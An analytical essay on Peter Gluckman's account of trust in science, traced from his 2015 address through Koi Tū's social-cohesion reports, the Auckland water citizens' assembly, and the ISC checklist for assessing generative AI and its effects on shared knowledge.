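# Peter Gluckman on trust in science and the erosion of the knowledge commons

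## Gluckman's career and his early account of trust, 2009 to 2018

Sir Peter Gluckman (born 1949) is a New Zealand paediatrician and biomedical scientist who became the first Chief Science Advisor to the country's prime minister in 2009. He held the post until 2018, under John Key, Bill English and Jacinda Ardern, and later led the International Science Council (ISC), which brings together scientific academies and unions. Since at least 2015 he has argued that easy access to information, whether reliable or not, makes it harder for democracies to agree on the evidence before they debate how to act on it. He made this case first about the internet, then social media, and most recently generative AI.

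Gluckman's other posts also linked science and government. He was founding chair of the International Network for Government Science Advice (INGSA) from 2014 to 2021, and was director of Koi Tū: The Centre for Informed Futures, a think tank at the University of Auckland, when he became president of the International Science Council (ISC) in October 2021 (International Science Council, 2021). The ISC was formed in 2018, when separate councils for the natural and social sciences merged. Gluckman handed over the presidency in Beijing in October 2026 to Robbert Dijkgraaf, a mathematical physicist and former Dutch education minister (Linthorst, 2026). He therefore speaks about the standing of experts after seventeen years in institutions that exist to raise it.

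### What he means by trust

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on another person, group or institution, and trustworthiness is whether the one relied on deserves that trust. People sometimes trust someone who does not deserve it, and Gluckman (2026) gives the example of a cyber-scam victim in *Sustaining the trustworthiness of science*, a keynote he gave in Tokyo. People can also distrust someone reliable, as when a patient turns down sound advice. Gluckman uses "epistemic trust" for the narrower case of trusting another person's claim to reliable knowledge.

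Disinformation is false information spread in order to deceive, whereas misinformation is passed on without that intent. Gluckman makes little of this distinction in his early writing. In *Science, policy and society*, the essay he wrote as he left the advisor's office in 2018, he treats the two as one problem, saying that people increasingly confuse "unreliable or intentionally false information" with robust knowledge.

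The knowledge commons is the stock of reliable knowledge, and the means of checking it, that a whole society shares. The phrase describes Gluckman's concern, but he doesn't use it in the Tokyo keynote or in his *Trusting the scientist* (2015), the address that contains his early view. The closest he comes in 2015 is to call science "a public tool and a common good". In Tokyo he worries about the contamination of the "record of science", meaning the published literature. In a foreword he co-signed for the International Science Council's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), he says science offers "an objective view of our shared world". He uses "global commons", for instance in his *Modern science* (2026), to mean problems that the whole planet shares, such as climate change.

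### The 2015 address

Gluckman delivered a shortened version of *Trusting the scientist* in Wellington on 10 April 2015, at the annual conference of the New Zealand Association of Scientists, and published a revised text later that year. He opens by remarking that people sometimes call the present a "post-trust society". He never quite defines the term, but he evidently has in mind two conflicting developments rather than a total absence of trust. People now have almost unlimited access to claims and counterclaims about science, many of which confuse them, and they are also calling more loudly than ever for scientists to help make law and policy.

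His survey evidence comes from a poll for New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment. Most respondents thought science was important, but nearly half found the science they heard about too complicated or too contradictory to understand. This is evidence that many people were confused, but it is not enough to show that they had stopped trusting scientists. In his farewell essay, Gluckman says he does not particularly like the terms "post-trust" and "post-fact", though he finds them powerful descriptions of how hard it is to tell robust knowledge from rhetoric. Yet in *The role of evidence and expertise in policy-making*, Gluckman (2018) still starts from the premise that trust is declining.

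Following the anthropologist Jonathan Marks, Gluckman defines science as a set of processes for gathering relatively reliable information, rather than a collection of facts. An expert's authority then comes from the integrity of those processes, including rigorous peer review. Most people will never be able to check the processes and have to rely on the people who carry them out, so Gluckman argues that scientists must earn trust.

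For a long time science could keep its distance from the public. Scientists developed their own norms in the nineteenth century, and Britain's Haldane report of 1918 helped to keep research free of political interference, but this independence also widened the gap between scientists and everybody else. Gluckman thinks that gap is no longer tenable. Governments now want help with climate change, biodiversity and social policy. These involve complex systems, the answers are probabilities, and the public cares a great deal about the outcome. Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz named this "post-normal science" in the early 1990s. On such questions anybody can exploit the uncertainties or pick out the findings that suit them, and Gluckman concedes that giving people more science does not easily overcome their biases.

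Values also play a part, and Gluckman thinks they should. Drawing on the philosopher Heather Douglas, he lists the points at which they enter research: the choice of question and method, the ethics of the work, and the judgement that there is enough evidence to act on. He thinks scientists should keep values, including their own, out of the collection and analysis of data as far as they can. Society then decides what to do with the results, and may restrict a technology whatever the science shows. As well as being legal, a technology needs public acceptance, or "social licence".

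Gluckman calls trust fragile and names four things that damage it: bad or fraudulent research, the application of science without regard for social licence, the unsettling pace of technological change, and the ease of finding pseudo-science online. The internet therefore has a fairly small part in the 2015 account, and much of the blame falls on scientists and those who apply their work.

Gluckman borrows two roles from the political scientist Roger Pielke. An "issue advocate" presents evidence to support a cause. An "honest broker" explains what scientists know and don't know, where they agree, and the drawbacks of each option. Gluckman considers both roles legitimate and accepts that scientists have the right to campaign as citizens, but he objects when they switch roles without telling the audience. He says scientists who speak in public should state the limits of their expertise and declare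 their interests, including money from campaigning organisations as well as companies. They should tell ministers in private the same thing they tell newspapers. They should also stop overselling their work, a fault he blames mainly on university press offices: "One scientist cannot cure diabetes 5 times in their career." If an audience finds the evidence hard to accept, he thinks scientists should change how they present it without changing the message.

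About half of New Zealand's publicly funded scientists worked in state-owned research institutes, without the academic freedom that the law gives to university staff. Gluckman thought it understandable that some of them wanted the same rules as academics, and he asked whether their managers had become too averse to risk, but he did not propose giving them the same freedom. This matters for his argument because an honest broker who needs an employer's consent to speak may be honest in everything she says and still leave the public wondering what she was not free to say.

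A bigger difficulty is that nearly all of these duties concern trustworthiness. A scientist who follows them will deserve trust but may not get it. Gluckman accepts in the address that some people will always find fluoride or vaccines abhorrent, on philosophical or other grounds, whatever the science shows. Because exposed misconduct does such obvious harm, good conduct seems necessary for lasting trust, but not sufficient.

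### "Dr Google"

In September 2017 Gluckman was still mainly criticizing his fellow scientists. Times Higher Education's *Chief science adviser attacks academic 'arrogance' on policy* (2017) reports that, at an event in Brussels on evidence in a "post-fact" world, he accused scientists of commenting on policy as though politicians decided on evidence alone. He called this "hubris", a word he applied to the public nineteen months later.

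As president-elect of the ISC, Gluckman gave an interview to Times Higher Education, *Engage with climate deniers and anti-vaxxers, says science chief* (2 May 2019). He ranked "Dr Google" as a bigger threat to evidence-based policy than populist politicians. He had in mind Donald Trump, who questioned the consensus on climate change, and the British politician Michael Gove, who had declared that the country was tired of experts. Gluckman saw both as symptoms of a broader problem that the internet had created.

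The mechanism is roughly that a search engine gives everyone an answer, reliable or not, and having an answer feels much like understanding the question. People then conclude that they no longer need someone who understands it better. But data need analysis and interpretation, as Times Higher Education quotes Gluckman saying. An expert supplies both, unlike a list of search results. A politician who sneers at experts is telling these people something they already half believe, which would explain why Gluckman saw the politician as the symptom.

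Gluckman's account is plausible, but in the interview he named no study to support either the mechanism or the ranking, and his own examples fit it rather badly. He talked about the anti-vaccination movement and people who reject climate science, but someone who joins a movement has not decided to work everything out alone. His remedy also does not follow from his diagnosis. If the problem were that people overrate what they can learn from a search, the obvious response would be to teach them how to search and when to stop. Gluckman instead urged scientists to find out what leads people to their positions, and he dismissed better science communication on its own as a trivial answer.

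A rival explanation is that open access to information changes whom people depend on, but not how much. Someone who would once have asked the family doctor now relies just as heavily on a dissident doctor or an influencer with a large following. In the terms above, people still trust others, but that trust no longer depends on trustworthiness.

The two explanations predict different patterns of trust. If access makes people feel that they can do without experts, confidence in scientists should fall in most fields as access spreads. If people use access to choose among experts, confidence should hold up in general and fall only on subjects where the mainstream answer offends some people's values or interests. The second pattern is closer to what Gluckman now describes. In Tokyo, citing a survey across 68 countries, he said that trust in science and scientists remains very high. Apart from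 a populist minority, he said, those who distrust science tend to do so by issue, and may reject vaccination or climate science while accepting many other fields. Within months of the interview, he had noticed that general trust was holding up. In *Science in a global perspective*, a lecture in Bergen that October, Gluckman (2019) observed that science and universities had so far been "largely immune from any decline in respect".

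This does not rule out the "Dr Google" explanation. Surveys record what people say about scientists, and someone can tell a pollster that he trusts them and then treat his own chest pain from a web page. People could therefore rely less on scientists in everyday life while still saying they trust them as much as before. Gluckman also often points out that a minority can be enough to cause political damage. Still, as an account of why people turn against vaccines or climate science, the idea that they think they no longer need experts looks weaker than the idea that they have found other experts they prefer.

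Gluckman has since written, in an undated book chapter, that distrust is less about the knowledge scientists produce than about science's position as an elite institution. This explanation does not involve the search engine, and it is close to the populist complaint he had treated as only a symptom in 2019. In the Bergen lecture he also shifted his focus from people who overrate themselves to people whom others manipulate. He said that rulers have probably manipulated knowledge for their own purposes for as long as organised societies have existed, but that digital media have changed the speed and the reach. He thought the question of "what is real and what is not" could become the ultimate threat to the use of science in public life.

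### The 2018 report on digital life

Some of the material for a better account was already in a report that Gluckman had co-written nine months before the "Dr Google" interview. In *Understanding wellbeing in the context of rapid digital and associated transformations*, Gluckman and Allen (2018) asked how digital technology was affecting human wellbeing beyond jobs and privacy, which had received most of the attention. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had requested the work from INGSA, which Gluckman chaired at the time. Kristiann Allen, his colleague in the science advisor's office, was INGSA's secretary.

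They drew up a set of tables without collecting new data, circulated them for comment, and took them to a workshop of 25 people, themselves included, in London in April 2018. Each row lists what a long-standing human practice is changing from and to, what people might gain and what might go wrong. The rows are grouped under the self, social life and civic life. The participants acknowledged that it is hard to trace a particular effect on wellbeing to a particular technology, so the entries are best read as informed conjecture. Even so, the philosophers of technology Burr and Floridi quote the report in their work on digital wellbeing, and the ISC later drew on it for a checklist on AI.

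The row on personal health care is the most useful for the "Dr Google" question. Gluckman and Allen suggest that people used to need skills for obtaining information because there was too little of it, but now need skills for distinguishing because there is too much and they have to cut it down. To do that, a patient must decide whose word to take, so she still relies on experts, though she may choose badly. Elsewhere in the tables, they list "false or unverifiable claims of expertise" among the likely drawbacks of a world in which anyone can claim to be a self-taught expert.

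The row on news media starts with effects on individual readers and moves on to effects on the population. Gluckman and Allen write that people once formed opinions from varied news, but algorithms now show them items that suit the views they already hold. Like-minded peers then reinforce those views and make them harder to change. Gluckman and Allen add fake news, falling trust in the press, and bloggers who do not meet journalists' ethical standards, and end the entry with the phrase "decline in civic reason". They give no figures for these claims. They also list benefits, including a hearing for marginal voices and for stories that the large media companies had passed over.

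The entry on politics, which is less expected, is that governments may lose authority by publishing more about themselves, and that more information can make a decision harder to follow, sometimes intentionally. This is in tension with the 2015 address, in which Gluckman treated transparency as a straightforward good, at least about conflicts of interest. If openness can feed scepticism, a scientist who discloses every uncertainty and funder might be trusted less despite becoming more trustworthy.

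The report mainly added a focus on groups to Gluckman's earlier account. In 2015 he had written about scientists and their audience, and in the 2019 interview he would talk about individuals and their search results. In the report, he and Allen complain that governments think about wellbeing too much in terms of individuals, and they ask for research on how groups form online, build their own norms and come to trust one another. Later research has also looked at groups. In *Misinformation as strategy*, Ecker, Spearing and colleagues (2026) attribute the spread of alternative realities to algorithms, influencers and users who make content together, and they argue that misinformation now serves to weaken shared standards of truth as well as to mislead. In 2018, Gluckman and Allen thought that probably nobody yet knew enough about how digital media affect trust between groups to set policy,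 or even to decide what to monitor.

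## Covid-19, polarisation and social cohesion, 2019 to 2023

Between 2019 and 2023, Gluckman's focus widened from trust in scientists to trust across society. His think tank, Koi Tū, published two reports on the subject. *Sustaining Aotearoa New Zealand as a cohesive society* (Gluckman, Bardsley and colleagues, 2021) examined what holds a democracy together. *Addressing the challenges to social cohesion* (Gluckman, Spoonley and colleagues, 2023) applied that analysis to New Zealand after Covid-19, shortly before an election.

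The work began before the pandemic, in January 2020, when Koi Tū gathered experts from several countries in London. They listed about 65 factors that might strengthen or weaken a society's cohesion. After several rounds of ranking, the team used statistics to group the leading factors into 14 clusters, including inequality, technological change and polarisation. Distrust of scientists and other experts, which had been Gluckman's main subject in 2015, is one factor in a cluster on foreign and non-government influence. The results are based on the experts' judgement of what mattered, which the team says reflects a global and largely rich-world view. In 2023 the team still did not know which factors mattered most to which groups of New Zealanders.

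### Two dimensions of trust

Social cohesion is the degree to which a society's members trust each other and its institutions enough to cooperate. Researchers have not agreed on a definition, and Gluckman's team adapted theirs from one that Joseph Chan and colleagues published in 2006. The two main dimensions of social cohesion are institutional trust, which is trust in bodies such as government, courts, media, universities and science, and social trust, which is trust between the groups in a society. The 2021 report uses the terms "vertical" and "horizontal" for these dimensions. On this view, groups can disagree about a great deal as long as they accept how their society makes decisions.

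Trust in government and trust between groups affect each other. When a government listens to some groups and ignores others, the ignored groups have a grievance against both the government and the groups it favours. Once groups distrust each other, a decision that suits one group can look to the others like proof that it controls the government. Gluckman and colleagues warned in 2023 that such conditions favour the rise of autocratic and populist leaders.

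Gluckman also told Alberto Lidji in the podcast interview *Sir Peter Gluckman, Director of Koi Tū and ex-Chief Science Advisor* (2021) that people who lose trust in politicians go on to lose it in other elites, including scientists. This is a reason why scientists who behave well can still lose the public's trust. He did not give this reason in his 2015 address.

Vaccination is the 2021 report's clearest example of why a country needs both institutional and social trust. People must believe the government and its medical advisers, and they must also believe that others will do their part. Gluckman and colleagues cite research from Europe and elsewhere linking vaccination rates to trust in government. They call the relationship "inverse", which must be a slip, since they argue that people with little trust in government resist vaccines.

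Part of the model is true by definition, because if cohesion consists largely of trust, losing trust reduces cohesion. But the claim that damage to one kind of trust spreads to the other could be false. The 2021 report criticises the New Zealand Treasury for separating two things that are "demonstrably intertwined", but it does not demonstrate that they are.

### From economic grievance to political deadlock

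Together, the reports describe a causal chain. Economic grievance and rapid change make people anxious and angry, and social media reward whoever exploits the anger. Political opponents come to dislike each other, then stop accepting the same facts, until society cannot agree on long-term decisions.

The evidence on grievance is mixed. In 2023 Gluckman and his co-authors cited official wellbeing reports and said that New Zealand had slipped against other countries on many measures over two decades. They wrote in one place that inequality appeared to be growing and in another that it had clearly grown, but gave no figure. They also reported that only half of New Zealanders trusted the government and that half distrusted by default. This evidence shows that grievance and distrust coexist, but not that one caused the other.

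There is better evidence for how misleading content spreads. Platforms earn money from attention, and the 2023 report cites a 2018 study by Soroush Vosoughi and colleagues, who found that false news spread faster than true news on Twitter. That finding concerns what people share, not whether they believe it. In the Lidji interview, Gluckman called social media perhaps the biggest single factor in the loss of both kinds of trust, but neither report compares causes in a way that would justify that ranking.

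Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of people in the opposing political camp, as distinct from disagreement on policy. The 2018 report described the role of algorithms and like-minded peers, and Gluckman's team add that attacks on personalities crowd out argument about policy. They cite a 2020 comparison of nine rich countries by the economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro as evidence that the trend had reached New Zealand. The economists found a rise in New Zealand, smaller than the American one, but a fall in five of the nine countries. They concluded that causes peculiar to the United States fitted the pattern better than causes common to all nine countries, such as the internet and rising inequality. This is awkward for Gluckman, whose causal argument relies heavily on the internet and inequality.

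A society can lose its common facts without becoming polarised. As advertising moved online, newsrooms cut journalists, and the outlets that survived turned towards entertainment to keep their audiences. As a result, more than 60% of New Zealanders avoid the news and more than half distrust it, according to the 2023 report. Many young people get their news only from social media, yet it is the least trusted source of news. Evidently people can follow a source without believing it, so heavy use of social media does not by itself show that they have adopted a different set of facts.

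Both reports simply assert the last step in the chain, that a divided society cannot settle long-term questions, and Koi Tū (2025) later repeated the claim. It is plausible for climate policy, for example, which has to outlast several governments. But the 2023 report also blames short-sighted government on a three-year electoral cycle, a single chamber of parliament and strict party discipline, all of which New Zealand had long before Facebook.

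Official figures support the claim that trust has fallen. The Ministry of Social Development (2024) found modest declines in some indicators of cohesion and significant declines in others, and trust in institutions was among the areas that had changed. It mentioned Covid-19, the storms of 2023 and the cost of living as possible causes, but did not conclude which was responsible.

### Science as a badge of identity

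In a UNESCO podcast, Gluckman argued that people accept or reject scientific conclusions to show which side they are on. This is his explanation for how political camps have come to hold different facts. In *Trust in science*, a talk in Italy, Gluckman (2024) linked this behaviour to "identity fusion", in which someone gives up their own view for that of a group they want to belong to. For such a person, changing their mind about climate change could mean losing friends, and clearer evidence is unlikely to make up for that.

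In the chapter *Science Diplomacy and the Global State of Affairs*, Gluckman gives two explanations for science denial. He calls it "an ideological badge", and he repeats his "Dr Google" argument that the internet has given people the false impression that they no longer need experts. The badge explanation also applies to accepting science, since someone can wear a mask or praise vaccines out of loyalty while knowing no more about viruses than their opponents.

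He has been less consistent about whether people reject only some science or all of it. In the 2024 talk he said that people used to reject science selectively, with greens accepting climate science but not genetic modification and conservatives often doing the reverse. Some, he said, now rejected science as a whole. In his 2026 Tokyo keynote, he again treated selective rejection as the usual pattern.

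### "Following the science"

During the pandemic, many politicians said they were just following the science. Gluckman thinks this did harm, because they were often pursuing other aims as well. In the 2021 essay *Covid-19, climate change and public decision making*, he argues that virtually every pandemic decision mixed evidence with politics and public opinion, whatever the decision-maker said. New Zealand and the Australian state of New South Wales had similar data but chose very different policies. Epidemiologists can estimate how many infections a lockdown will prevent, but that estimate cannot settle how many weeks of lost schooling are justified to prevent them.

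A minister who credits the whole decision to science avoids having to defend that trade-off. This harms scientists, because anyone who objects to the policy then seems to be objecting to them. Gluckman says this happened with vaccines, when people confused the science of immunisation with the politics of making it compulsory. He also says that some scientists made dogmatic or paternalistic statements, and that both scientists and politicians too often failed to admit uncertainty. He criticises the mixing of science and politics, but ends his essay with the instruction to "vaccinate, vaccinate, vaccinate".

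In February 2022 protesters against vaccine mandates set up camp in the grounds of New Zealand's Parliament and stayed for about three weeks, until police removed them. The 2021 report had described a smaller protest there in November 2021, which brought together people with little in common except rage against the system. Some of the language at that protest was anti-Semitic and Islamophobic. In *Social cohesion straining at the seams*, Koi Tū's press release for the 2023 report, Gluckman and Bardsley say that "weaponised narratives" on social platforms can lead to the kind of split seen in the occupation. They use the term for stories that combine falsehoods over time to turn people against institutions or each other.

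The occupation fits the chain, but the mandates could also explain it more simply. They barred unvaccinated people from certain jobs, and people who lose their jobs to a government policy can be angry without any influence from algorithms. Gluckman's team partly accept this, writing in 2023 that many such protests around the world reflected a sense of lost agency, and that governments were slow to give up their emergency powers, which sometimes went beyond what public safety required. They did not survey the protesters, so they cannot say how much of the anger came from the mandates and how much from what people had read online.

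### Changing how politics works

The 2023 report lists 12 actions to raise institutional trust and seven to raise social trust. Most of the first group concern politicians and officials, who should agree to stop personal attacks, obey the Official Information Act, stop timing the release of awkward papers to avoid attention, and regulate lobbyists more tightly. The actions on social trust include teaching children about disinformation and how complex systems work, strengthening public broadcasting, and supporting sports and community groups in poor areas.

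The authors put a lot of blame on social media but propose little to change it. They would like rules against anonymous personal attacks, but doubt these could work until countries agree that platforms are publishers and so subject to libel law. Until then, they want the public to shun such attacks and the media to stop amplifying them. They also say without qualification that fact-checking and simple rebuttal do not work, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports.

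Gluckman had already argued for political reform in *Deepening our democracy* (2022). He calls New Zealand's democracy "shallow" because voters elect a powerful Cabinet every three years and then have few means of holding it to account. The country has no upper house, the governing party can block inquiries by select committees, and Parliament is so small that backbenchers who offend their party risk their careers. Consultation is often short and tokenistic. He wants stronger parliamentary processes and more use of deliberative methods, in which ordinary citizens study and discuss a question before advising on it.

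### The Auckland water assembly

Koi Tū tried such a method in 2022 with Watercare, Auckland's water utility, by asking a citizens' assembly to choose the city's next source of water for the years after 2040. The case study *Citizens’ assembly on the next source of water for Tāmaki Makaurau Auckland* (2023) reports that they sent 12,000 invitations, 8,000 by email and 4,000 by post, and got 320 responses. They then chose 40 respondents who together matched the city's adults in age, gender, education, ethnicity and home ownership. The members met for four days between 6 August and 24 September, with three short online meetings, and questioned experts on six options.

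The citizens' assembly chose direct recycled water, which is wastewater treated until it is fit to drink. People in Singapore and Namibia already drank it, but New Zealanders did not. According to Koi Tū's *Citizens' assembly recommends direct recycled water for Auckland's future water source*, the 37 members who presented the recommendation thought it cost-effective and liked that it would reduce wastewater. Talking on the third day with Watercare's head of Māori strategy and the chair of a forum of local Māori tribes made them feel secure about suggesting it. They added that Watercare would have to teach the public about the water's safety and should keep investigating desalination. In a minority report, some asked for two or three members to sit on the committee planning future supplies.

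Bardsley, who helped run the project, said that the subject was very contentious at first and that the agreement showed how powerful the process could be. The agreement shows that a few dozen strangers can judge an unfamiliar and slightly off-putting technology on its merits if they have time and access to experts. But a person's view of recycled water was not a sign of political allegiance, so the assembly did not have to overcome the kind of division that worries Gluckman most.

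Recruitment is a bigger problem. Fewer than 3% of those invited responded, and matching the census on age and education does not make the volunteers' trust in institutions typical. The Public Service Commission's *Deliberative processes*, official guidance on the method, warns that the time required can leave only the very civic-minded and the already political, although paying people helps. People who think the system is rigged are presumably among the least likely to commit four days to the process.

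An assembly can also damage trust if nobody acts on its advice. Watercare promised not to reject the recommendation without a very good reason, and by February 2023 it was studying the regulations and the engineering. Wright, Buklijas and Rashbrooke (2024) found 15 deliberative exercises in New Zealand since 1996, and say that the bodies they were meant to influence ignored many of them. In 1996 a jury of 14 Wellington residents voted 12 to 2 against selling the city's electricity company, but the city council sold it. In 2007 and 2008 about 700 people took part in a national deliberation on testing embryos and foetuses. About 30% of participants changed their thinking and became more tolerant of people who disagreed with them. In 2009 a new government abolished the council that had run the deliberation.

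### When distrust is deserved

The businessman Rob Campbell objected to the 2023 report in Newsroom, a New Zealand news site, that June. He argued that losing trust in an old order can be necessary for change. Gluckman's own distinction between trust and trustworthiness supports him, because people are right to withdraw trust from an institution that does not deserve it. Much of the 2023 report also supports him, since its complaints about lobbyists, buried papers and sham consultation are good reasons to trust government less. The report cites the 1975 Māori land march and the 1981 protests against a South African rugby tour as campaigns that changed society, though neither was an example of social cohesion.

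Gluckman and his co-authors wrote in 2021 that cohesion does not require unanimity, and that a society needs people to challenge ideas so that it can correct itself. On this view, distrust that leads people to march for a better law is compatible with cohesion, unlike distrust that leads them to give up on law-making. This distinction is sensible but hard to apply while a protest is still going on. Suspicion of the concept itself has also lasted. The University of Auckland's *Is the concept of 'social cohesion' just obfuscation?* (2026) describes Koi Tū as having used the concept to commend the Ardern government's response to Covid-19. That description is incomplete at best, given what the 2023 report says about emergency powers.

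Others worry that a campaign against disinformation will become a campaign against free speech, since somebody has to decide what counts as false. Gluckman discussed the 2023 report in an interview with the Free Speech Union, a group that campaigns against restrictions on speech. The report concedes much of the point. It says that people have deliberately used the label "disinformation" to discredit inconvenient opinions, and that some claims fall outside the official account without being provably false. It generally favours education over legislation, but says the problem is big enough to need both. Koi Tū's *Submission to the Independent Electoral Review* (2022) had asked for more public money to combat misinformation and disinformation.

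The 2023 paper also says that the right to free speech should come with an obligation to be a "constructive citizen". This is unobjectionable as advice on manners, but making it a condition of the right would bring back the original worry. Somebody would have to decide who was being constructive, and people who distrust the government would expect it to decide against them.

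## Generative AI and public judgement of new technologies, 2023 to 2025

By 2023 Gluckman was asking how a society should judge a technology that changes faster than governments can write rules for it. The technology was generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request. In *Speech at the launch of international technology framework*, given in April 2024, he recalled that leading scientists had asked him about eighteen months earlier whether the ISC would act as an independent assessor of new AI technologies. After talks in New York, Geneva, Paris and Brussels, the ISC decided that this was impractical.

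The talks convinced Gluckman that the debate had moved from high-level principles to regulation in general before anyone had worked out what to regulate, why, or which risks needed managing. UNESCO, the OECD and others had published such principles for AI, which he thought were easy to write and of little practical use. He and Hema Sridhar, a former chief science adviser at New Zealand's Ministry of Defence, drafted a checklist to fill the gap. The International Science Council published it for comment in October 2023 as *A framework for evaluating rapidly developing digital and related technologies*, and in revised form six months later as *A guide for policy-makers*.

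### What the checklist asks

The checklist is a long table of questions about a technology or, more often, one use of it. Gluckman and Sridhar took many of them from his 2018 report on digital life and from an OECD scheme for classifying AI systems. The International Science Council sorts the questions into five groups: wellbeing, trade and the economy, the environment, geopolitics, and the technical features of the system. The questions include whether a system might make people lonelier and whether it could compromise the role of a country's reserve bank. The technical questions apply only to AI, so anyone assessing synthetic biology would have to replace them.

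The 2024 version added criteria for the science system and for social licence, a concern of Gluckman's since 2015. The guide lists supporting public discourse and establishing social licence among its possible uses. In Koi Tū's *Call for framework to evaluate new AI tech*, Sridhar said that companies should be thinking about how to get social licence too. But the checklist's only question about social licence is whether concerns about privacy, trust or morality could affect acceptance. A ministry could use it to foresee every objection and still not have the public's consent, and the guide doesn't explain how to seek that consent.

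Users are supposed to consider every criterion without prioritising any, even if some quickly prove irrelevant. Gluckman compared this with a pilot, who has to go through the whole checklist even when she expects to find nothing wrong. The comparison supports completeness, since a skipped item may be the one that matters, but it is a weaker argument for not ranking the criteria. A pilot knows the right answer to each item and stays on the ground if she gets a wrong one, whereas the ISC's questions are open and the guide does not specify which answers should stop a launch. It suggests that governments could use the checklist to set their own risk thresholds.

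The table ranks all its rows equally, which is most awkward for the worst outcomes. The International Science Council recommends a "relatively precautionary approach" because enough credible experts are worried, and it accepts that some harms from AI could be "existential in magnitude". Yet no row directly covers human extinction or a loss of control over AI. The nearest rows cover how autonomous a system is, whether people oversee it, and whether anyone can predict jumps in its capability, and they rank equally with a row on the format of the data.

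Gluckman told the trade journalist Heather Wright that the conversation had to get beyond whether AI would "create a nirvana or destroy the world" (*Kiwi researchers launch global emerging tech framework*, Wright, 2024). He may have wanted to keep the subject in proportion, and his advice is reasonable for assessing most uses of AI. But someone can take a calm view of most uses and still think that a small chance of catastrophe deserves more weight than any other consideration.

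Commenters on the 2023 draft suggested testing the framework on case studies. The International Science Council (ISC) replied that this would be a significant undertaking, might narrow how others saw the framework, and was best left to policy-makers working with local experts. It published the checklist as an editable spreadsheet with its *Unlocking the Future* (2024), which recommends the checklist for the impact assessments required by the European Union's AI Act. The ISC was still promoting it to decision-makers a year later in *Science and AI for the SDGs* (2025), a set of slides for a United Nations forum. No government appears to have published an assessment that uses it.

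### A news assistant as a test case

Under "distorted realities", the checklist covers whether people's methods for telling what is true still work. This question applies to an AI assistant that picks out and summarises a person's news each morning. A newspaper reader can see who wrote a story and compare it with another paper's version, but a summary that blends six reports removes most of those clues. *Information resilience* (Platow, Hirst and colleagues, 2026), a report by academics for Australia's National Science and Technology Council, makes the same point about chatbots, which can sound authoritative without showing where a claim came from. Links to the original stories would help at least the readers who click on them.

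The "news media" criterion covers polarisation, trust in the press and journalists' standards. It is useful because it draws attention to people who may never use the assistant. If the assistant's summaries are good enough, fewer readers visit the outlets that paid for the reporting. If those outlets then send fewer reporters to events such as council meetings, the assistant has less to summarise. Gluckman says the checklist covers benefits as well as harms, but the 2024 wording of this criterion leans slightly towards harms. The 2023 draft asked whether public debate would become "more or less polarized", while the 2024 guide asks only whether it will become polarised.

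The question under "politics and social cohesion" is whether political views will become more entrenched and some groups more marginalised. Much depends on how an assistant is designed. One might notice that a reader skips stories about climate change and stop offering them. Another might give all users the same five main stories and personalise only the rest.

"Scientific system" covers research integrity and trust in science. If an assistant drops the caveats from a small study, then reports the opposite result a month later, its users could think that scientists cannot make up their minds. "Disinformation" concerns whether governments or anyone else could use the system to spread falsehoods. Someone who plants articles where the assistant will find them could reach people who would never visit a dubious website, although a careful assistant might filter out such articles better than its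 users would.

The checklist identifies several things that a developer could easily miss, such as the need for links, caveats and a common core of stories, but it does not settle whether the assistant should go ahead. Suppose the assistant brings reliable news to people who now avoid the news, but takes a tenth of local papers' income. The checklist has no weights for comparing that benefit with that loss, and no thresholds for deciding whether one false summary in a thousand is acceptable. According to the guide, some properties of a technology may also become apparent only after its release, so many of the answers would be guesses.

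Leaving out the weights is defensible because countries differ in what they value, but somebody still has to supply them. The guide does not propose it, but a citizens' assembly like the one on Auckland's water could do this, since how much local journalism to risk for convenience is not a technical question.

### Personalised "truths"

In *Social cohesion*, a commentary that Koi Tū published in September 2025, Gluckman and Sridhar argue that ChatGPT and similar tools increasingly curate content for each individual and are replacing traditional media and local news. They say this creates personalised "truths" and erodes "any mechanism for shared or collective trust". The media used to provide information that many people had in common and to hold institutions to account.

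The commentary cites no study for the claim about personalised truths, and the opposite is also possible. If millions of people asked the same few AI models their questions, they might get more similar answers than they got from a hundred newspapers. A handful of companies could then have too much influence over what people believed.

Gluckman and Sridhar also discuss governments that use AI to make decisions about the public. They think AI might help with long-standing social problems, but they worry about ethics, transparency and biased data, and recommend formal, independent oversight of how government uses data and AI. This follows from Gluckman's older argument about trustworthiness, because people have more reason to trust a system that an outsider can inspect. Such oversight would not address the personalised truths, which come mainly from private companies. For those, they call only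 in general terms for technologies such as AI to be made transparent and accountable.

AI could also divide people who never use it. In his September 2024 talk in Italy, Gluckman said that AI, synthetic biology and quantum technology were emerging at a destabilising rate and largely without regulation. He said they would at least raise fears, and that "fears are the fuel of affective polarisation". If he is right, a calm public assessment of a new technology is worth having even when the technology turns out to be harmless, and people who warn about AI, including Gluckman, should be careful not to add to the polarisation.

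Together, these arguments imply a circular problem that Gluckman and Sridhar do not spell out. A society needs shared evidence to judge AI, and AI may weaken that evidence. A government can commission surveys and experiments to find out whether news assistants are dividing the public, but citizens also have to accept the results. If the assistants do give people different versions of the facts, they will give them different versions of those results too. The "distorted realities" question has the same problem, because people have to use their methods for telling what is true to check whether those methods still work.

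The difficulty is serious only if AI does a lot of damage to what people believe or whom they trust. Researchers have tested for some of this damage.

### How far AI changes beliefs

In an early paper, *Misinformation reloaded*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued that three fears about generative AI were overblown: that it would produce more misinformation, better misinformation, and misinformation tailored to each reader. On quantity, they argued that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. Misinformation was already plentiful and free, yet the average internet user saw very little. A small, active group with low trust in institutions or strong partisan views consumed most of it. They argued that extra supply would not enlarge this group or give anyone more time to read.

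On quality, they pointed out that forgers had used Photoshop for decades, and that AI could improve reliable news too. Because people see far more reliable news than misinformation, the appeal of misinformation would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news for the net effect to favour misinformation. On personalisation, they argued that reaching people costs more than writing messages for them, and that political advertising has small effects whether or not it targets individuals.

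The argument about demand still looks strong. It also fits Gluckman's view that people reject science to show which side they are on, since such people do not lack information. But Simon, Altay and Mercier relied mostly on evidence from rich democracies, and they set aside two possibilities that matter more now. One was that AI would accidentally mislead well-intentioned users, and the other, which they called entirely speculative, was that chatbots would form relationships with people and then feed them falsehoods. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week, so the companies that run them already have an audience.

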